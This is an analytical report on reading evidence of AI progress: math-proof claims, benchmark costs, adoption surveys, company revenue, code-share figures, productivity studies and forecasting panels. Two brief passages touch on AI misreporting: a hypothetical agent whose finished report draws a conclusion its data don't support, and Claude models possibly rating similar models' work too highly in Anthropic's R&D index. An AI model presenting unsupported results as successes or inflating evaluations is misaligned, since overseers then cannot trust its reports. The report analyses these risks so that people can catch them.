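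OpenAI is in a dispute of this kind over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to The Next Web, OpenAI told journalists that an internal model, using about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, had proved that solutions to the equations can break down in finite time. OpenAI had not yet published the proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Dated prompts and records of what the model could access might settle the dispute, but checking the proof can't, because even a correct proof doesn't show where its ideas came from.

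Even when a system works alone, an observer can mistake a finished piece of work for a successful one. Suppose researchers give an agent the question from their unpublished study, so it can't look up the answer. The agent writes working code and a complete report, but the researchers find that the data don't support the report's conclusion. An observer who checked only whether the agent had produced code and a report would record a success.

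### How many attempts, and at what cost?

OpenAI also published a cost for its ten results of August 2026, which Willison (2026) understood to be less than $2,000 per problem. Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. If OpenAI had spent $2,000 on each of 100 problems and solved ten, each solution would have cost $20,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős so that successes could be compared with the number of problems attempted, which had been missing. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models worked without human guidance or internet access and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean.

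A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős had worked on since 1931, but this didn't count because it cost $405 at Astra's actual prices, which was over the limit. The evaluators had tracked the spending using a cheaper model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's.

Epoch then ran more attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different setup. The resulting success rate depends a lot on what one counts.

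| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems (7%) at least once. Those attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, while the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem. Citing "5 of 68" alongside the $300 budget would therefore understate the cost of that result.

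The 3% also isn't Astra's chance of solving any given problem on the list. It solved two of the problems every time and never solved most of the others. A few failures don't prove that it can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds in half of its attempts would still fail three attempts in a row one time in eight.

The repeated attempts also make the comparison between models more convincing. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, always for less than $300, while each of the other models had failed at both, though with only one attempt per problem. Luck is a much less likely explanation for this than for a two-problem lead alone over any one of the other models, which could easily be luck. If Astra and an equally good model solved two problems between them, there would be about a one-in-four chance that Astra solved both.

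A different set of problems can give a very different rate. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online, and experts referee the AI systems' answers. Tao reports that 7 of the 10 problems in the second batch received an acceptable solution from at least one of four systems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. These problems were known to have short proofs, and the systems could answer in ordinary mathematical prose. Claiming either that AI solves 70% of research problems or that it solves 3% would be misleading, because each rate applies only to its own set of problems and rules.

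### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model more capable than Astra. The manuscripts belong to 372 families of results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so 722 is the number of manuscripts, not of solved problems.

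OpenAI disclosed more than it had for earlier results. It gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and used one fixed procedure for most of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, but the independent advisory group it had consulted recommends disclosing such details.

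Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, which is not a success rate because one family may cover several of the problems and some results are only partial solutions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems that aren't in the release. Some of the published proofs may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let outsiders judge how hard the whole set was.

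Retraction Watch, which tracks research errors and misconduct, reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two more relied on. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found them in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with spotting the error behind the withdrawals.

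Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this is not a usable error rate unless we know how many manuscripts people have fully checked. The share of main results with a Lean proof is a better figure to cite. Infobae put it at about 42% in late November. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results, or about 4% of the 4,000 problems. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the results without a Lean proof.

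Human checking is slower, partly because of how the manuscripts are written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called one prominent result "a serious hallucination". A chatbot's answer can't confirm or refute a proof, though it is a reason to check the proof more closely.

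News reports can also overstate how far the checking has gone. Engadget wrote that the advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed the findings, and ETV Bharat reported that the group regarded publication as the start of a process. Anyone who wants to cite a confirmation should look for a named person or group that states which proof it checked.

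Lean also can't confirm how the model reached its results, so we can know that a proof is correct without knowing how much people helped. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advised readers to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the results.

FrontierMath Erdős offers a partial check on OpenAI's selection of results, because Bloom had fixed his list of problems before the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, including the five that Epoch had solved with Astra. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. Since all 68 problems had been open in August, this is good evidence of rapid progress on difficult problems. But the total of 17 shouldn't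 be compared with Astra's benchmark score of 2 of 68, because the solutions did not all come from one model or under the $300 limit.

### Turning single cases into a rate

To measure a success rate, an observer has to choose the tasks before seeing which ones the system can do. Epoch does this with a second set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. It runs each model four times on every problem with the same token budget, and adds a solution to its main chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. In February 2026, OpenAI similarly tried all ten problems in First Proof's first batch and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

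A specialist can do the same on a smaller scale. For example, a chemist could list 40 open questions from her field, give a model one attempt at each with a limit of $50, and ask a colleague to check the answers.

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 4 |
| Not yet checked | 3 |
| Wrong | 6 |
| No answer within the budget | 22 |

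The model has given confirmed new answers to 5 of the 40 questions (12.5%). That rate could rise to 20% if all three unchecked answers prove correct and new. The four answers it found in the literature are successful searches, so they belong in a separate count. If every attempt used the full budget, the test cost $2,000, or $400 for each confirmed new answer.

The log should also include the date she searched the literature. If an older paper turns up later, she can move that answer to the second row and publish the corrected rate with a new date.

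By the time she tests the next model, its training data may include some of the answers. She should exclude those questions from both models' results before comparing them. Epoch plans to make the same correction to FrontierMath Erdős.

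## Reading deployment, revenue and usage data

Few people will run a test like the chemist's, but hundreds of millions use AI, and surveys, company accounts and software archives record some of that use. These data, which people often cite as proof that AI is improving, can support that claim only indirectly, because how much people use a system depends on many things besides its ability.

### From capability to use

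Before a firm uses a new AI tool, it has to hear about the tool, afford it, get access to it, trust it and reorganise some work around it. Suppose 1,000 firms could benefit from a tool. Of these, 60% know what it can do, half of those can afford it, half of those trust it with their data, and a third of those have changed how they work. That leaves 50 users. If the price then falls until every firm that knows about the tool can afford it, there will be 100 users, although the model is the same. But a much better model may gain no users for a year if nobody has time to reorganise.

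Revenue and usage depend on more than how capable the models are. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, credits OpenAI's recent growth partly to better models and partly to "aggressive price cuts". Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict and India 0.27 times as much, even though the models were no less capable in India. Across countries, use rose strongly with national income.

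Reorganising work can take a long time even in a company that is eager to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling programmers' output with AI. The company paid for the tools and set no limit on their use, but still needed ten months.

### Surveys of firms

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the survey represents all US employers outside farming and provides new data every two weeks. The Bureau doesn't sell AI, so its figures are a useful check on those from companies that do.

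The survey originally asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". On 17 November 2025, the Bureau changed the question to cover use in any business function, according to Poleg's note beside his chart of the series. A furniture maker that used AI only to write job adverts could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. According to TechInformed, the change almost doubled reported use.

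| Period | Question | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | In producing goods or services | About 10% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | In any business function | 18% |
| Early May 2026 | In any business function | 19.8% |
| July 2026 | In any business function | 22% |

Only the increase from 18% to 22% is growth, because only those figures are answers to the same question. Comparing the first row with the last would wrongly suggest that use more than doubled in well under a year. The July figure comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also gives a figure of 22%, but as the share that firms expected to reach within six months. A citation should specify which 22% it uses.

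Businesses have recently predicted their own use of AI quite well, even if the technology itself has surprised people. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and actual use in June was in line with this (Federal Reserve, 2026). Late in 2025, over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and TechInformed reports that just over 21% were doing so in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, however, firms expected faster growth than they got.

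The national percentage also counts a bakery with three employees the same as a bank with 30,000. When the working paper weighted firms by number of employees, the 18% became 32%. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* adds that use grew between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. Both percentages measure only whether a firm uses AI, not how much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Firms could therefore use AI much more without changing either percentage.

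Spending records give a much higher figure. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the share of businesses using AI at 46.6%, based on what they pay for. Ramp sells company cards and expense software, and its customers are probably keener on new software than the average business. Its data miss staff who use free AI tools and count firms that pay for a subscription nobody uses. Ramp had a good point about the old Census question, since a software company might not know whether it "produces goods". That explains part of the gap, but 46.6% is still more than twice the share on the new question.

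### Users and revenue

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion. Somebody who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as somebody who runs an agent all day, so the total shows how widely ChatGPT is used but hardly anything about what it can do. The number of paying customers is better evidence of value, because they have decided that the paid version is worth more to them than the free one.

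AI companies and journalists often describe revenue as a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. If a company brings in $1 billion in December, its run rate is $12 billion, even if it brought in only $5 billion that whole year. The run rate reflects the latest sales but assumes they will continue.

OpenAI's figures show why a run rate needs a second source. On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing unnamed people familiar with its finances. In November, reports of an investor call put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, adds that OpenAI had told investors in September that its run rate was about $50 billion.

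A reader can check these numbers against each other. A run rate of $50 billion means about $4.2 billion of revenue in one month. If that month was September, then revenue averaged about $2.9 billion a month in July and August, which is plausible for a fast-growing company. A run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September and an average of only $2.1 billion in the two months before. Annual recurring revenue has no standard accounting definition, so the Axios figure may include contracts that had not yet produced revenue, and it isn't safe to cite as OpenAI's actual revenue.

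OpenAI's latest reported annualized revenue is about $50 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate had not changed in two months and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections. OpenAI does not publish accounts and declined to comment on the third-quarter figure, which Bloomberg attributed to one unnamed person. A careful writer would cite the latest figure as "about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to press reports".

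Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026, is a better source for the company's figures. A US company must file this document before it sells shares to the public. The filing must contain audited annual accounts, and the company is liable for false statements in it. Figures for part of a year are usually unaudited, and according to the cover page, the information is incomplete and may change.

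| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion |

The annual figures are in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026), and the second-quarter figure is in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Subtracting second-quarter revenue from the $16.29 billion for the half-year gives first-quarter revenue. Multiplying second-quarter revenue by four gives a run rate of $46 billion, but Anthropic booked only $19.7 billion in the twelve months to June, so calling the run rate "annual revenue" more than doubles the true figure. The same calculation for the third quarter gives a run rate of about $68 billion. Anthropic left the line for its own run-rate figure blank in the filing.

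Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion are not quite comparable. When a customer buys access through a cloud company such as Amazon, the cloud company keeps part of the price. Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method gives $100 in revenue and the second gives $80.

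The filing can also make the business look worse than it is. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year in its headline. About $72 billion of that is an accounting charge recorded because Anthropic had become more valuable. The loss from running the business was $0.7 billion.

Strong revenue is good evidence that customers find a product useful, but revenue growth is a poor measure of AI progress. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. A customer who switches from Anthropic to OpenAI also lowers one company's revenue and raises the other's without any change in the use of AI.

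Most of what Anthropic's customers spend depends on how much text the models process. If a newer agent reads three times as many files to finish the same job, revenue can rise with no gain to the customer. Five customers also account for about a quarter of revenue, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

The revenue of Anthropic's suppliers is even weaker evidence. *Anthropic's IPO* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing services. Some of the growth in Amazon's AI sales may therefore come from money that Amazon itself invested. An observer who cites both companies' growth as separate signs of demand may be counting the same dollars twice.

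### What AI companies report about their own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI speeds up its own development. The companies define and collect their own figures.

The simplest of these is the share of code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a figure Anthropic published in June 2026. The two figures don't show a trend, because they come from different companies that count in their own ways.

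AI can write a large share of the code without doing a large share of the work. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and an AI tool adds 400. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the engineer is writing as much as before, and the benefit depends on what the extra 400 lines do. The share also rises more slowly as the tool writes more. To reach 90%, it would have to write 900 lines, more than twice as many.

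Outsiders can measure AI's share of public code because coding agents often leave a signature in the files they change. Results differ mainly because outsiders count different things.

- *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 129,134 projects on GitHub and estimated that 16% to 23% had adopted coding agents. A project can count even if an agent made very few of its changes.
- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study. This is a minimum, because some AI tools leave no trace.
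- Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* estimated that AI had helped to write about a third of new functions (small units of a program) in the United States by the end of 2024. It was based on code in one programming language, Python.

A chart joining these three points would show AI's share falling. None of them contradicts Anthropic's 80%, since a company that builds coding agents probably uses them more than the average project does.

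Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The estimated share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. It uses a similar method in its public reports on how people use Claude, asking Claude questions about anonymised conversations, including how successful Claude was (Anthropic, 2026).

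A model may rate the work of similar models too highly, and a newer version may give higher ratings than the previous one for the same work. Anthropic could check for this by having people rate a random sample without knowing the date of the work, and by rating the February work again with the August model. Even an accurate index would not show that Claude became 26 times as capable, because a modest improvement can move many equally hard tasks from "helps" to "leads" at once, as with benchmark scores.

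Anthropic published the 26% figure in September 2026, but that same month it reported no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress. METR's later estimate of about 1.9 times supersedes that finding but is sensitive to the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

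Anthropic has also become less confident that the threshold is far off. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, Anthropic's safety policy defines a level of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and the company warned in an amended share filing that it might reach that level imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

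Anthropic staff gave a far higher number in informal polls and interviews. Users of its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). They may be overestimating, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. But a large gain for individuals can also become a smaller gain for the company. If AI does half of the work 12 times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job is finished only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has itself described this effect, saying that human review of code is now the bottleneck.

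Ramez Naam doubts any runaway acceleration because he found that OpenAI's agents reliably complete only short tasks. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he also argues that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam calculates that the process by which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself without growing human and computing effort.

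Naam's reading and Anthropic's 26% are compatible. Research contains many short tasks, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work while people still choose the projects, combine the results and step in when a long task goes wrong. The data also come from two companies that define success differently. Naam's argument is mainly about whether acceleration will sustain itself, so it doesn't refute METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has recently been faster. He agrees that the field needs better data.

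### From more code to more software

He and colleagues could measure output more directly because the company in their study gave them its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025, before the company set its target. By April 2026 they averaged 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

AI did not necessarily cause all of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose use did not change over the same months. This removes the effects of anything that affected the whole company, such as a busy season. Their main estimate is that developers with the level of AI use seen in April 2026 produced 1.46 times as much as they would have without AI. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average increases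 of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows as people use AI more.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Reviewers could not keep up, as the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of those reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. None of these figures measure how much the additional code was worth to customers.

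*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed software further towards the customer. This study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers also produced the results for one type of coding agent cited earlier. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because some supposed non-users from the same year would probably have been using AI privately.

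They then added up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Output after adopting all three, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

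The 2.8 times is the same result as the "180% more coding activity" in many summaries, and the 1.3 times is the 30% increase in releases. The 2.09 from He and colleagues is for pull requests, so it doesn't contradict the 30%. Demirer and colleagues found a larger increase than 2.09 for pull requests. The two studies broadly agree where they measure the same thing, although one figure describes a single company's total increase and the other estimates the effect of adopting the tools.

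Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work needed at each stage. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and what people contribute afterwards. At 0, neither could replace the other at all, as with left and right shoes. If both inputs start out equally important and human effort stays fixed, the formula economists use for this implies that tripling the AI input raises output by only 24%, and unlimited AI input would raise it by 26%. A better coding model would then barely increase output until people could review more code or AI could take over the review.

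More releases don't guarantee more use either. The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which could provide some of the benefit.

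Company earnings show a similar pattern. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings was flat at 37%. That share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so gains could have grown among those 37%. The flat share is still evidence against a claim that the benefits are spreading quickly to new firms, though not evidence that AI has stopped improving.

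### When usage supports a claim about capability

Usage data supports a claim that AI has gained a new ability when the use requires that ability, began after the ability appeared, and continues when users pay for it.

The use requires the ability if an older model could not have done the job. The Census figures fail this test because they count a firm that drafts emails with a 2023 model as a user. The timing matters because growth that began before a model's release must have had another cause, at least at first. Growth that begins afterwards may still be due to a price cut or an order from management, so an observer should check for those too. Payment matters because people try free and novel things that they soon abandon. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much. This suggests that customers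 keep paying, but it doesn't show what they use the models for, so it can't identify an ability by itself.

Suppose an observer claims that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first model able to write complete code changes for a working company. Records from the company described by He and colleagues appear to support this claim strongly. AI-written pull requests there rose from almost none to about 90% of the total, and the steepest rise came after Opus 4.5 was released.

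This use does seem to require AI that can write whole changes, and most of the changes passed review. But the company applied the "created by AI" label itself, and the researchers couldn't see how it chose which changes to label, so some may have involved a lot of human work.

The company evidently thought Claude Code, the main tool, was worth paying for, since average spending on it rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. But the developers weren't paying and had a target to meet, so we can't tell from the records whether they would have used it as much if they had been free to choose and had paid for it themselves.

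The timing doesn't support the claim. The records don't show which model each developer used, and AI use was already growing when Opus 4.5 came out. The researchers also tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model had appeared. They found as large an effect on output for the fake release as for the real ones, so their method can't separate the effect of a better model from that of people using AI more each month.

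The observer can still cite the study for a weaker claim: "By April 2026, AI tools were writing most of the code changes at one software company, which was paying about 20 times as much per developer for its main tool as it had nine months earlier." To support the claim about Opus 4.5, the company would have had to give the new model to a random half of its developers and keep the rest on the old one for a few months.

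## Finding out what was expected, and by whom

Usage records and test scores show what AI has done, but not whether anyone expected it to do less. An observer can only learn that from an expectation somebody wrote down before the result was known. Opinion polls seem an obvious source, since pollsters have asked the public about AI for years.

### Why most polls don't record expectations

Polls about AI mostly measure hope and worry. Stanford HAI's yearly review, the *AI Index Report 2026*, collects results from several. In one of them, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. It found that 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and that 52% felt nervous about them. A person may be nervous because AI is improving quickly or because companies are relying on AI that doesn't work well, and the poll doesn't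 distinguish between these reasons.

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked US adults and AI experts about the next 20 years. Among the experts, 73% thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The question measured whether people expected the effect to be good, so the gap doesn't show that the public underestimates AI. Someone who expects AI to take over most office work by 2030, and dreads it, would give the same answer as someone who expects it to be a nuisance.

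Some poll questions come closer to a forecast. Pew also found that 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years. That answer includes a direction and a period but no amount, so a loss of a thousand jobs would confirm it as well as a loss of 50 million. In the Ipsos poll, 11% of people thought it "very likely" that AI would replace their current job within five years. That answer includes an event and a deadline, but one person may mean 60% by "very likely" and another may mean 95%.

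To record an expectation, a pollster has to ask for a number or a date and say in advance which source will settle the question. "Will AI lead to fewer jobs?" could become "How many cashiers will official US statistics count in 2030?" The pollster can also ask for a low figure, which the respondent thinks the count has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure, which it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The distance between the two shows how sure the respondent is.

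### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions of this kind to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month. It started the panel in June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's three groups.

The 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The researchers built lists of highly cited authors, people who had worked on leading AI models, and staff of well-known think tanks, and they let invitees recommend others. Of the 4,013 people on their main lists, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey.

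The 60 superforecasters come from Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of people with excellent forecasting records. Most of them had finished in the top 2% of a tournament on world politics run by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers invited 67 and 60 took part, a far higher response rate than the experts had.

The public group has about 1,400 members. The researchers first invited about 2,600 people who had been especially engaged in the institute's earlier projects on an online survey platform. They then looked for more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree, because too few had joined.

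The researchers reweight the answers of the experts and the public, counting some people's answers more heavily so that each group resembles the population it represents. For example, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on the risks of AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Counting each of their answers about half as much corrects the imbalance. Staff of the top AI companies were underrepresented, at 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. Neither correction changed the main results much.

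Reweighting can only correct for traits that the researchers have measured. If the busiest people at AI companies expect the fastest progress and never answer surveys, giving more weight to their less busy colleagues won't recover their views. The public group has a similar weakness, because the researchers weight it by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party, but not by engagement. The typical member spent 29 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations for the answers, which most people wouldn't do. It is therefore safer to write "LEAP's public panel expected" than "the public expected".

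Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers explain why the public expects less progress than the experts. They compared members who had forecast accurately in other studies with members who had not, and found no consistent difference in how much progress the two groups expected. The comparison makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, but it can't show what less engaged people think.

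### How far apart the groups are

LEAP's eighth wave of questions, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, shows its clearest contrast between the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports two forecasts about METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching eight hours |
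|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups almost agreed about 2026 but differed by up to nine years about eight-hour tasks. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the horizon doubled every seven months, METR's first estimate, that would take ten months and models would reach eight hours in late 2027. In the public's median answers, the same step takes about ten years. Some respondents may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, while others may never have worked out what the trend implied. The public panel gave a much later date than the people with the best forecasting records, and these forecasts are specific enough for anyone to compare with METR's results.

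The figures for the end of 2026 have a small caveat. METR published a new result on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so anyone who answered after that could have seen it.

LEAP also shows whether expectations change. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, using the writer Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, of the century, such as electricity; and level 9, of the millennium, such as agriculture. Respondents divided 100% of probability among the levels, which gives an average level for each person.

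| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public's forecasts hardly changed. A change of 0.07 is equivalent to moving 7 percentage points of probability up by one level. But this question is about AI's effect on society, so the small change doesn't show that the public failed to notice how much more AI could do. Someone impressed by the new models could still think that laws and habits would limit their effect until 2040.

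The next two waves were on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and its report on the tenth wave covers possible benefits such as longer lives.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and can revise their answers at any time. Between August 2025 and July 2026, its median date for the first "weakly general" AI system moved later, to August 2028. This seems at first to conflict with the rising estimates on LEAP.

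A forecast date can move later even if nobody has lost confidence in AI. Someone who always thinks the event is two years away will give a date one year later each year. The forecasters in 2026 may also have been different people from those in 2025, whereas LEAP can compare the same people's answers over time.

The question is also narrower than its title suggests. A single system has to pass four specific tests, including learning the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Developers have little reason to attempt this combination, so a forecaster could expect very capable AI soon and still give a late date.

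Metaculus is most useful when it has a question on the exact ability an observer cares about. It often doesn't. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the site has only a small selection of general-interest questions.

### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, it asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should be similar. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. A writer could therefore cite 2116 to argue that experts had been too cautious, or 2047 to argue the opposite.

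LEAP had a different problem with one of the 18 questions in its first three waves. The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, then asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the researchers first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

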